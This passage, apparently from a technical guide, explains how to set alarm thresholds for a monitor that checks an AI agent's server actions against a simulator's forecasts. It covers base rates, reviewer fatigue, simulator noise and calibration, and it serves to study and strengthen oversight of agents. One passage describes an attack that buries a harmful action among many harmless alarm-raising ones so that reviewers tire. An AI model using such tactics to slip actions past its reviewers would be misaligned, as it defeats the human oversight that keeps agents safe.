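The cost rule gives 32 false alarms a day, and the reviewers can handle 40. When the cost rule gives fewer false alarms than the reviewers can handle, the company should follow the cost rule. Reviewers can use the spare time to check a random selection of tasks that raised no alarm, which is one way to learn what the monitor misses. Here the choice barely matters, because the two thresholds differ in cost by about $20 a day. The cost curve is flat near its lowest point, so rough estimates of the costs are good enough.

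The table also shows why the company should apply the cost rule to alarms at the threshold, not to the average alarm. At a threshold of 3.15 points, about 9% of all alarms are correct, but an alarm that only just clears the threshold is correct about 1% of the time. If the company lowered the threshold until only 1% of all its alarms were correct, reviews would cost almost as much as it saved on failures. The top row of the table is close to that point.

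The conflict is harder to resolve when the cost rule gives more false alarms than the reviewers can handle. Suppose a miss costs $20,000. The rule then gives a threshold of 2.58 points and 191 false alarms a day, nearly five times the reviewers' capacity. Lowering the threshold would not achieve the calculated savings, because an alarm prevents nothing if nobody examines it. For now, the company has to stay at 3.09 points.

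With the threshold at 3.09 points, about 1 in 130 alarms just below it would be real. If a miss costs $20,000, examining one of these alarms is worth about $150 and costs $20, so the company should hire more reviewers or find a cheap automatic check that dismisses some of the false alarms. If it can do neither, it can block the agent from taking the most dangerous actions.

Any false-alarm budget implies that a miss is some number of times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody chose that number. With a budget of 40 false alarms a day, the number is about 130. A manager who thinks the true number is 10 or 10,000 has a reason to reconsider the budget.

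### Precision and the base rate

Even at the threshold that suits the reviewers, about 12 of every 13 alarms are false. The reason is the base rate, the share of all tasks that contain a failure. With b now standing for this share, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate per task,

precision = b × D / (b × D + (1 − b) × F).

On the servers, b is 0.2%, D is 82% and F is 2%, which gives a precision of 7.6%. If half of all tasks failed, the same monitor and threshold would have a precision of 98%.

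Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that because computer break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful a system for detecting them can be. The server monitor has the same problem. If it caught every failure but still raised alarms on 2% of healthy tasks, its precision would rise only to 9%. Halving the false alarm rate without catching more failures would raise precision to 14%.

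A high base rate has the opposite effect and can make a poor monitor look good. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used recorded runs to map which kinds of step follow one another, then built a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent spends too much of its run in loops. They tested it on runs of SWE-agent, which tries to resolve reported software issues. The monitor caught 95.5% of failures, on average about a third of the way through the run, with a precision of 85.9%.

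However, 84.3% of the runs failed, so raising an alarm on every run would have had a precision of 84.3%. The monitor's precision was only 1.02 times that. Cho and colleagues report that raising an alarm on every run scored slightly higher than the monitor on F1, a measure that combines precision and detection (0.914 against 0.904). Solving the precision formula for F shows that the monitor raised alarms on about 84% of the successful runs. With the same detection and false alarm rates on the company's servers, it would raise about 1,680 false alarms a day and have a precision of 0.2%.

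Results on other collections of runs show that precision is hard to interpret without the base rate. On SWE-smith, a set of synthetic coding runs, the monitor raised an alarm on practically every run, so its precision of 16.0% was again just the base rate. On customer-service tasks for an airline, precision was 76.0%, which was lower than on SWE-agent but 1.27 times the base rate, so the alarms carried more information. The ratio of precision to base rate is also limited, because precision cannot exceed 100%, and on SWE-agent the ratio could never exceed 1.19. The false alarm rate and the detection rate are better guides to how a monitor would perform elsewhere, provided that healthy tasks and failures look much the same there.

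Cho and colleagues also tested simpler alarms on SWE-agent that used only the measure of looping, and suggested two thresholds for different purposes:

| Looping threshold | Precision | Detection rate | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | Alerting a human operator |
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | Automatic intervention, such as resetting the agent |

Using a stricter threshold for the more disruptive response agrees with the cost rule. But the precision at the 0.750 threshold is again almost entirely due to the base rate, since it implies that the monitor raised alarms on about 72% of successful runs. The 0.957 threshold produced no false alarms, but the test included only about 63 successful runs, so a false alarm rate of a few per cent could have gone unnoticed. A rate of 2% would make about 99% of this monitor's alarms false on the company's servers.

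### How well reviewers keep paying attention

The reviewers' capacity is 40 alarms a day only if they judge the fortieth as carefully as the first. Most of the evidence on reviewer fatigue comes from coding agents that ask permission before they act. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 figures, and 97% by August. People also switch the prompts off, which is a clearer sign of fatigue. Anthropic reported in August that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

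Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the company's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

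The test has several limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose. They knew they were in an evaluation, though not what it measured, which might have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a comparison between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the prompt at random. It also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made its classifier the default. In the same announcement, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and such changes make up much of the server agent's work.

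Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the misses, since the testers let through about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session. Nearly all the prompts they answered were harmless, whereas about one in 13 of the server company's alarms would be a real failure. The company's reviewers may well stay more alert, but the test can't show how much more.

A survey and a study of user reports suggest similar habits outside the laboratory. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. The answers are self-reported and the sample was not representative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files.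 In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often to avoid hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. An alarm on the servers should therefore show the predicted load, the actual load and the list of changed files next to the command.

Cutting the number of prompts may not restore attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote standing rules about what an agent could do without asking. They saw fewer prompts about actions that overstepped the agent's task, but they approved more of those actions. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. The prompts covered only actions that the users' own rules had reserved for a case-by-case decision, so comparing this design with others does not isolate the effect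 of the number of prompts.

If reviewers' attention falls as alarms accumulate, a lower threshold can let more failures through. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. When that number was 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57% through. This pattern follows from the assumed decline, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real reviewers.

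Under the same assumptions, a higher threshold could help the server company catch more failures. Suppose its reviewers are perfectly reliable for the first 40 alarms a day and then tire at that rate. At a threshold of 2.33 points, the monitor would flag 3.8 of the 4 daily failures, but it would also raise 365 false alarms, and the reviewers would recognise only about 1.3 of the failures. At 3.09 points, the monitor would flag 3.3 failures, and the reviewers would recognise nearly all of them.

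An attacker could exploit this weakness by burying one harmful action among many harmless ones that also set off alarms. In Turan's simulation, a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that escalated 26% withstood the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind, where researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down in this way.

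The company can build its reviewers' reliability into the cost rule. If they recognise only a share r of the failures that reach them, each correct alarm saves r × C_miss on average, and the break-even probability becomes

C_false / (C_false + r × C_miss).

If r is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, about 1 in 15 alarms would have to be correct for reviewing them to be worthwhile, instead of 1 in 101. The company could estimate r for its own reviewers by slipping recorded failures into the day's alarms and measuring what share they catch.

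## What a noisy simulator does to false alarms

The threshold of 3.09 points keeps the server monitor within its budget because the deviations of healthy actions have a standard deviation of 1 point. Some of that spread comes from the servers and some from the simulator. If the simulator's forecasts get worse, the same threshold raises more false alarms, even though the agent and the servers work exactly as before. (The company's figures are still invented.)

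### Where healthy deviations come from

Part of the deviation comes from randomness in the world. If the agent restarts the same service twice under the same conditions, the load will differ a little because customers' requests arrive at random times. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces language models that predict, among other things, what a Linux terminal prints after a command. The model's instructions include a sample output from copying a code repository, with a transfer speed of 8.53 MiB per second. No simulator could predict that number exactly, so a monitor that compared terminal output character by character would find a deviation on nearly every download. Measurement errors have the same effect, because the monitor has access only to the reading, not the true value.

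Many learned simulators also draw each forecast at random from a range of possible outcomes, so they can give two different forecasts for the same action. Even if the simulator's probabilities are perfectly accurate, a single draw varies as much as the real outcome does, which doubles the variance of the deviation.

A constant bias makes every forecast too high or too low by the same amount. For example, the company might build its simulator and then install a logging program that adds 1 point of load to every machine.

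Finally, the size of the error can depend on the situation. A simulator may forecast restarts well but moves of large databases badly. *MLE-World* kept failed runs in its training data because a simulator trained only on clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs. The error can also depend on much earlier events. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file called report.txt. The command prints nothing useful, but a later attempt to read the file should produce an error. If the simulator has lost track of the deletion, it will predict the file's contents, and the monitor will find a large deviation when the agent merely checks that the file is gone. The paper's simulator keeps an explicit record of the current state and treats anything missing from the record as unknown. Its predictions were better than those of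 a language model given the whole history in one prompt.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in a model's knowledge. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as something that more evidence may reduce.

### Adding up the variance

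Let d be the actual outcome minus the predicted one. For a healthy action in situation x,

d = b + g(x) + w − s,

where b is the constant bias and g(x) is the additional error in that situation, which averages zero over all healthy actions. The random part of the outcome is w and the random part of the forecast is s, and both average zero. The variance of their difference is

Var(w − s) = Var(w) + Var(s) − 2 Cov(w, s).

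If the simulator's random draws are independent of what happens on the servers, the covariance is zero. The variance within any one situation is then

σ² = σ_w² + σ_s².

We combine the two sources of randomness by adding their variances, not their standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation of the world's randomness on the servers is 0.6 points and that of the simulator's is 0.8. The total variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, which gives the standard deviation of 1 point used so far.

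Across all situations, the variance also includes the variance of g(x). The bias b moves every deviation by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the variance. A company that checks only the standard deviation of its healthy deviations will therefore miss a bias of any size.

The assumption of independence can fail when a forecast starts from a noisy reading. Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and Barreau (2026), in *Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes*, predict each state of a system from the previous reading. Each reading is the outcome of one step and the starting point of the next, so a reading that is too high by chance typically pushes one deviation up and the next one down. On the servers, a single bad load reading could raise two false alarms in a row. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues account for this link between neighbouring steps when they calculate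 the total variance, then set the threshold directly from the false alarm rate they will accept. The calculation requires knowing how large the noise is.

### The same threshold with a worse simulator

Suppose an update to the simulator doubles the standard deviation of healthy deviations from 1 point to 2. With the world's randomness unchanged at 0.6, the simulator's would have to rise from 0.8 to about 1.9. The false alarm rate per action becomes

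2 × (1 − Φ(3.09 / 2)) = 12.2%,

and the rate per task of 10 actions becomes 1 − (1 − 0.122)¹⁰, or about 73%. The company would get about 1,455 false alarms a day instead of 40. At $20 each, they would cost $29,100, more than three times the $8,000 that it would lose to failures with no monitor at all. The monitor would also catch fewer failures, because random errors sometimes cancel part of the 4-point shift. Detection at the old threshold falls from 82% to 68%.

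To return to its 2% budget, the company would have to double the threshold to 6.18 points, which is above the average deviation of a failed action. Detection would then fall to about 14%. Since 4 tasks fail each day, the monitor would catch 0.56 failures a day on average, or about one every two days.

The table compares this with the other kinds of error. In the last row, one of the ten actions in each task has a standard deviation of 3 points and the other nine stay at 1. Failures are equally likely to affect any of the ten.

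| Simulator | Healthy tasks with a false alarm at 3.09 points | Threshold that restores the 2% budget | Detection rate at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 3.09 points | 82% |
| Standard deviation doubled | 73% | 6.18 points | 14% |
| Forecasts 1 point too low | 17% | 3.88 points | 87% |
| Forecasts 1 point too high | 17% | 3.88 points | 19% |
| One very noisy action per task | 32% | 6.98 points | 2% |

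A bias of 1 point causes the same number of false alarms in either direction but has opposite effects on detection. Forecasts that are too low add a point to an overload's deviation, and forecasts that are too high subtract one. The noisy action harms detection the most because it causes nearly all the false alarms and so determines the threshold for the other nine actions.

These calculations assume that errors on different actions are independent. With the standard deviation doubled, the share of healthy tasks with a false alarm could be as low as 12% if false alarms cluster in fewer tasks.

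Noise has a similar effect on real machines. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, recorded 240 runs of a robotic crane, of which 80 were healthy and 160 included a collision or a weakened motor. They measured each run with motion capture and the crane's own sensors, and again with cameras alone, which gave much noisier readings. They scored three detectors that relied only on prediction error by average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. The detectors scored between 0.77 and 0.86 with the accurate measurements and between 0.41 and 0.53 with cameras alone, an average drop of 44%. Random scoring would give 0.17. The extra noise came from the measurements rather than the simulator, but a detector that uses only the deviation can't distinguish between the two sources.

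### Subtracting the bias

A constant bias is the easiest error to correct. The company averages the signed deviations of healthy actions and subtracts the result from every later deviation. Absolute deviations would not work, because with a standard deviation of 1 point they average about 0.8 points even when there is no bias. Averaging 100 actions gives the bias to within about 0.2 points, while averaging 4 gives it only to within about 1 point.

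A single correction won't help if biases in different situations cancel out. Suppose the simulator's forecasts are 1 point too low for restarts and 1 point too high for database moves, and the agent does equal numbers of each. The average deviation is zero, so the company subtracts nothing, and 17% of healthy tasks still set off an alarm. The company has to estimate a separate bias for each type of action.

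What looks like bias may also be a real fault. If a memory leak slowly adds 1 point of load to every server, a correction based on recent tasks will hide the leak. Beddow and colleagues found a related problem on the crane. Their simulator estimates hidden properties such as motor strength, and updating this estimate during the run meant the forecasts could adapt to a weakened motor. Compared with fixing the estimate at its healthy value, updating it lowered the average precision of the prediction error from 0.90 to 0.81 with accurate measurements and from 0.59 to 0.50 with cameras. Any tolerance that adapts during use risks hiding faults in the same way.

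### Scaling by action type or state

Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation for its type of action keeps the noisy action in the last row of the table from determining the threshold for the other nine. At a scaled threshold of 3.09, the false alarm rate returns to 2% of tasks and the monitor catches 74% of failures, up from 2% with a single unscaled threshold.

Nearly all of that gain comes from the nine quiet actions. For the noisy one, the scaled threshold corresponds to 9.3 points of load, and the monitor catches only 4% of its failures. Scaling stops one unpredictable type of action from making monitoring worse for the rest, but it can't make that action predictable, so the company needs another check for it, such as a postcondition.

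Engineers who monitor machines have long done the equivalent by moving the threshold instead of rescaling the deviation. *A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012) credits the idea to Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock, who proposed a threshold that allows for uncertainty in the model. Moving the threshold can keep the false alarm rate constant while conditions change.

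In the crane experiment, Beddow and colleagues compared several ways of measuring how far a run lies from healthy ones. Dividing each quantity by its healthy standard deviation raised average precision from 0.83 to 0.92 with accurate measurements and from 0.67 to 0.75 with cameras. The Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations, added at most another 0.02.

The company could go further and scale each deviation by the simulator's estimate of its uncertainty for that action, which would account for differences within a type. On the crane this brought a smaller gain, from 0.88 to 0.90 with accurate measurements and from 0.55 to 0.59 with cameras. Scaling by uncertainty can also make a monitor worse. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) reports a test of five models trained to predict movements in PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a block. The test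 used 700 normal sequences and 5,250 artificially altered ones. The plain prediction error had an AUROC of 0.982, and dividing it by the disagreement among the five models lowered this to 0.972.

A likely reason is that the models also disagreed more about the altered sequences. Their disagreement alone had an AUROC of 0.828, so dividing by it would tend to shrink the scores of the cases the monitor was supposed to catch. In the cable-plugging test by Ward and colleagues, high uncertainty was a good sign of failure, so dividing by it would lower the scores of likely failures. Or's result comes from a single run, and his alterations broke the match between movements and commands, which favours plain prediction error. He also notes that disagreement among models is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty. A simulator's own estimate of its uncertainty can be wrong too. *STORI* (2025) found that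 the variance predicted by two learned simulators of a video game did not match the game's.

Scaling works only if the company can tell which situation it is in. In the deleted-file example, two commands to read a file look the same, and only the history explains why one forecast is wrong. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that calibration cannot repair a model that leaves out an important variable or has the wrong structure. To fix such errors, the company has to give the simulator the missing information.

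### Averaging several simulator runs

If the simulator's forecasts are random, the company can run it several times for each action and compare the outcome with the average forecast. With n independent runs, the variance becomes

σ² = σ_w² + σ_s² / n.

Randomness in the world remains because the action happens only once. The table shows the result on the servers, with the threshold lowered each time to use the full budget of 2% of tasks.

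| Runs averaged | Standard deviation | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 points | 3.09 points | 82% |
| 2 | 0.82 points | 2.55 points | 96% |
| 4 | 0.72 points | 2.23 points | 99% |
| 10 | 0.65 points | 2.01 points | 99.9% |

The company has to lower the threshold to get most of this benefit. If it averages four runs but leaves the threshold at 3.09 points, false alarms almost disappear and detection rises only to 90%. The gain also depends on how much of the noise comes from the simulator. If the standard deviations were instead 0.8 for the world and 0.6 for the simulator, four runs would raise detection to 94%, and no number of runs could raise it above about 97%.

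Averaging does not reduce bias, and a bias causes more false alarms once the threshold is lower. With four runs and a threshold of 2.23 points, a bias of 1 point would cause false alarms in more than a third of healthy tasks, compared with 17% before. The company should therefore correct the bias first.

Using several different simulators helps only if their errors differ. Models that learned from the same incomplete records may all make the same mistake, and averaging their forecasts won't remove it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns of such shared failures when a system that evaluates behaviour shares data and internal representations with the system that produces it. A simulator that always gives the same forecast for the same action has no random error to average out, but it may be wrong every time.

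Averaging also fails when healthy outcomes are distinct. Suppose a service is equally likely to return on either of two servers after a restart, so the load on server 12 ends up near 40 or near 80 points. The average forecast is 60, and every healthy outcome lies about 20 points from it. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) describes the same problem in models that give a single prediction, because they learn to predict the mean of the possible futures. The paper evaluates a simulator that can produce several futures by drawing three and measuring the error of the one closest to the real outcome.

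A monitor could score actions in the same way. With three draws, 12.5% of restarts would still cause a false alarm because all three draws would land on the wrong server. Ten draws reduce that to about 0.1%. But extra draws also make it more likely that one will resemble a failure, so the company must set a new threshold for the closest-draw score.

### Measuring deviations on real tasks

The company can compare one simulator run with another as often as it likes without touching the servers, but this would measure only the part of the noise that comes from randomness in the simulator's forecasts. A simulator that always gives the same forecast would show no deviation at all. Any bias would also go undetected, because both runs share it.

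On the servers, the difference between two simulator runs has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or 1.13 points, which is slightly more than the true figure of 1 point. But if the simulator also has a bias of 1 point, the resulting threshold of 3.49 points still causes false alarms in about 6% of healthy tasks, three times the budget.

The company therefore has to measure deviations on real healthy tasks. Beddow and colleagues trained their simulator entirely on simulated data but used 10 healthy runs of the real crane to establish which deviations are normal. They warn that the crane's working conditions must stay the same, because a harmless change may also set off alarms.

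Simulator runs are still useful for finding out where the noise comes from. The company can measure the simulator's variance, here 0.64, by repeating the forecast for one action. It can then subtract this from the variance of real deviations for the same kind of action in similar conditions, here 1. The remaining 0.36 is the world's randomness plus any situation-dependent error that the grouping missed.

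This breakdown also helps the company decide whether to collect more training data. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues compared the model's error with the noise for two simulated systems, using a Gaussian process, a type of model that estimates the error in each of its forecasts. For a pendulum, with 10 training runs, the two contributed about equally, so either more data or better measurements would have helped. For an oscillator, with 30 training runs, the model's error was already much smaller than the noise, so more data would have made little difference. They tested only runs from altered systems, so the false alarm rates they quote are predicted by their theory, not measured.

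### How much drift a monitor can detect

The server example assumes that a failure shifts one deviation by 4 points at once. *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, a 2026 preprint by Zhe Hong, examines faults that start small and grow. It uses four simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. For each robot, Hong trained a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The prediction error was the squared difference between the predicted and observed states. Each test ran for up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong began adding a false offset to the robot's velocity readings. In the main test, the offset grew steadily, reaching ε × t after t steps. Hong tested 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 runs for each combination of settings.

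Three families of detector monitored the prediction error. The first smoothed the error over time and raised an alarm when it stayed several standard deviations above normal. The second checked for an increase in the error's variance over 50 steps, and the third checked for errors above the 95th or 99th percentile of the normal period.

Every detector raised almost no alarms below a certain ε and raised them in almost every run a little above it. This boundary depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For detectors in the smoothing family, it lay between 0.0003 and 0.004 on HalfCheetah and between 0.007 and 0.012 on Hopper.

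The simulator's average error did not predict where the boundary would be. Hopper had the most accurate simulator of the four, with an average error of 0.002, but needed the strongest drift before an alarm went off. HalfCheetah had the least accurate, at 0.163, and its detectors picked up much weaker drift. This may be because, as in the server calculations, detection depends on how far a fault moves the deviation compared with the healthy spread, and the average error measures neither. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators for agents, treats accuracy as the limit on how useful a simulator can be for choosing or checking actions. For monitoring, a simulator with a large but steady error can still be a good basis.

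The shape of the error distribution also mattered. In Hong's fitted curves, doubling the smoothing detector's threshold multiplied the weakest detectable drift by about 1.3 on HalfCheetah but by about 2.5 on Ant, where large errors were more common in normal operation. The error also wandered in runs without drift, and CUSUM, which accumulates evidence over time, gave false alarms in more than 95% of them.

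Larger networks made more accurate forecasts but did not move the boundary. On HalfCheetah, the average error fell from 0.254 with the smallest network to 0.145 with the largest. Hong attributes the unchanged boundary to the detector dividing by the normal standard deviation, which shrinks along with the error. This explanation is incomplete, because if the noise shrinks and the effect of the drift does not, the drift should become easier to detect, as it does on the servers when the company averages several forecasts. The boundary would stay the same only if better forecasts also reduced the effect of the drift, or if the improvement was too small for the test to detect.

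On Walker2d, detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs at the weakest drift, and Hong treats these as false alarm rates. Hong then corrects each detection rate by subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by one minus the false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 44%, for example, a detection rate of 60% becomes 29%. After this correction, the boundary was about 0.002 for all the detectors. That is hard to reconcile with Hong's statement that no detector on Walker2d did meaningfully better than chance at a drift of 0.003, which is above the boundary.

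The weakest drift is also an imperfect substitute for no drift. Even at an ε of 0.0001, the offset reaches 0.07 by the end of a run. On Ant, the most sensitive detectors had their boundary at this ε, so some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

Hopper often fell over before any alarm went off. At an ε of 0.05, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector reacted in time. Hong attributes this to detectors needing about 50 steps of data after the drift starts, and concludes that some failures are beyond what any internal monitor can detect. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because Hopper fell in about half of all runs even with almost no drift, and the percentile detector used a window of only 5 steps, so 50 steps is not a minimum for every detector. But if an action on the servers can do damage within seconds, an alarm based on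 the outcome may come too late, and the company needs a check before the action.

### Is periodic drift undetectable?

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* claims that no method based on prediction error can detect periodic drift. In this test, the offset followed ε × sin(2π × 0.01 × t), completing a cycle every 100 steps. Detection rates were indistinguishable from zero on all four robots, even at an ε of 0.5. Hong argues that positive and negative offsets cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no information about the drift.

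The comparison with steady drift is uneven because the steady offset grows to 700 × ε after 700 steps, while the periodic one never exceeds ε. Hong reports that at an ε of 0.01, steady drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its normal level and periodic drift left it unchanged. But by the end of the run the steady offset was 7 and the periodic one at most 0.01, so we would expect a large difference whether or not the drift was periodic.

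Cancellation is also an odd explanation for a squared error. If r is the ordinary error in a reading and δ is the part due to drift, then

(r + δ)² = r² + 2rδ + δ².

The middle term averages to zero if r is zero on average and unrelated to δ, but δ² is never negative, so it cannot cancel. For an oscillation with amplitude A, δ² averages A²/2. If a faulty meter on the servers made load readings swing 4 points up and down, the average deviation would stay at zero, but the average squared deviation would rise from 1 to 9. The errors should have canceled even less in the percentile detector, since its window covers only a twentieth of a cycle.

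Part of the drift could also cancel in another way, because the false offset affects both the reading the forecast starts from and the reading the monitor compares with the forecast. In the formula Penacho Riveiros and colleagues derive for small reading errors, an offset v that stays the same from one step to the next contributes −Jv to the deviation, where J measures how strongly the predicted change depends on the starting reading. If J is small, a slowly changing offset will barely affect the deviation. This would apply to any slow drift, periodic or not.

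Neither the smaller offset nor this kind of cancellation fully explains the result at an ε of 0.5. On HalfCheetah, the most sensitive smoothing detectors detected steady drift at an ε of about 0.0003, when the offset was at most 0.21. A periodic offset with an amplitude of 0.5 exceeds 0.21 for more than 70% of each cycle, and it usually changes much faster from step to step. Some of the six detectors in the periodic test should have detected it, unless they were much less sensitive than those on HalfCheetah.

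The zero detection rate on Walker2d is also surprising, because the detectors raised so many alarms there at the weakest steady drift. If most of those alarms were false, similar ones should have appeared in the periodic test, unless Hong subtracted them first.

The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that periodic faults are undetectable in principle. A company worried about them can add an oscillation to the load readings in recorded tasks, run the monitor on the altered records, and increase the amplitude until the alarm goes off.

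## Fitting the threshold to recorded tasks

So far, the server company's thresholds have come from formulas, because the example assumes that healthy deviations follow a normal distribution with a known spread. A real company knows neither the shape of the distribution nor its spread, so it has to set the threshold from records of healthy tasks. (The company's figures are again invented.)

The company collects healthy tasks, runs the monitor on them and records the highest score in each. It sorts these scores and chooses a threshold near the top of the list. The highest score is enough because a task sets off an alarm exactly when that score is above the threshold. The company also no longer has to assume that the actions in a task are independent.

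### Collecting healthy tasks

The agent does about 2,000 tasks a day, so the company could record 1,000 healthy ones in half a day. But a sample from one morning would contain no nightly backups, so it is better to draw tasks at random from several weeks. The company should also leave out any task used to train the simulator, because a learned simulator forecasts its own training data unusually well. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) split the healthy records at random, train the scoring model with one half and set the threshold with the other.

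Repeated runs of one task add less information than the same number of different tasks would, so Gao also calibrates on one score per case, not one per attempt. If the company's 1,000 records were 100 runs each of ten scripts, its effective sample size would be closer to ten than to 1,000.

Unnoticed failures among the "healthy" records raise the threshold. About 20 of every 10,000 tasks on the servers fail. These hardly matter with a budget of 2%, which allows about 200 of every 10,000 recorded tasks to score above the threshold. A budget of 0.1% allows only about 10, and most of those would be failures. The threshold would then rise from 3.9 points to about 4.3, and the detection rate would fall from 54% to about 40%. Reviewers can prevent most of this by checking only the highest-scoring records, since the rest have little influence on the threshold. Discarding healthy tasks just because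 they scored high would make the threshold too low.

### Three standard deviations

A common shortcut is to put the threshold three standard deviations above the mean. Even if deviations are normal, about 2.7% of ten-action tasks then set off a false alarm, which is over the company's 2% budget. Other distributions do much worse:

| Distribution of healthy actions | Actions beyond 3 standard deviations | Tasks with a false alarm | Standard deviations needed for a 2% budget |
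|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.27% | 2.7% | 3.1 |
| Skewed (exponential) | 1.8% | 17% | 5.2 |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 1.4% | 13% | 5.9 |

Waiting times often roughly follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few long ones. The heavy-tailed distribution is symmetrical but produces very large errors much more often than the normal distribution. The table assumes independent actions, as before.

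A single bad reading can also inflate the standard deviation. Suppose 999 deviations have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a faulty meter adds one of 100 points. The standard deviation rises to 3.3, which puts the threshold at 9.9 points, and the monitor would miss almost every failure. If the threshold is taken from a sorted list of the deviations instead, the same reading moves it by one place at most.

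Counting recorded tasks saves the company from having to find a distribution that fits its scores better. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) argue in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* that choosing a distribution can be difficult or inappropriate, because real data need not follow any well-known one.

### How many calibration alarms to allow

Let n be the number of calibration tasks, α the false-alarm budget and A(t) the number of calibration tasks whose highest score is above the threshold t. The plain quantile rule takes the lowest t for which

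A(t) / n ≤ α.

With 1,000 tasks and a budget of 2%, the rule allows 20 calibration alarms, so the threshold is the 21st-highest score. The rule doesn't guarantee that alarms on new tasks will stay within the budget, because it sets the threshold using the same tasks on which it counts the alarms. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets and set a threshold on each for a false alarm rate of at most 5%, but only about half of the thresholds achieved it. Using five-fold cross-validation, which averages the false alarm rate over five parts of the data, did not help.

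Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, adds a small correction. For a yes-or-no alarm, it takes the lowest t for which

(A(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next task as an alarm in advance. With 1,000 tasks and a 2% budget, A(t) + 1 can be at most 20.02, so the rule allows up to 19 calibration alarms and the threshold is the 20th-highest score.

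The guarantee assumes that the next healthy task is exchangeable with the 1,000 calibration tasks, meaning that every order of the 1,001 tasks is equally likely. The next task is then equally likely to hold any rank. It sets off an alarm only if it ranks in the top 20, which has a probability of 20/1,001, or just under 2%. This holds for any shape of distribution.

The method also covers losses other than a yes-or-no alarm, such as the share of a task's actions that the monitor interrupts. If L_i(t) is the loss on calibration task i and B is the largest possible loss, the rule becomes

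(L_1(t) + … + L_n(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The loss must never increase as the threshold rises.

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can still produce more false alarms than the budget allows. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that the error rate varies between calibration sets and follows a beta distribution. For the company, nine in ten calibration sets would give a false alarm rate between about 1.3% and 2.8%, or between 27 and 55 false alarms a day. Reviewers who can handle 40 alarms a day could therefore get 55 every day until someone sets a new threshold.

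A high-probability bound protects against an unlucky calibration set. It keeps the false alarm rate within the budget for all but a share δ of calibration sets. Tong and colleagues derive an exact rule from the sorted scores. The threshold may allow a calibration alarms if

Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summing over i from 0 to a,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing a or fewer alarms in n tasks if the true false alarm rate were exactly α. If that probability is small, the true rate is unlikely to be above the budget. With 1,000 tasks and a 2% budget, the sum is 3.8% for 12 alarms and 6.4% for 13. At 95% confidence (δ = 5%), the company can therefore allow 12 alarms and use the 13th-highest score as its threshold.

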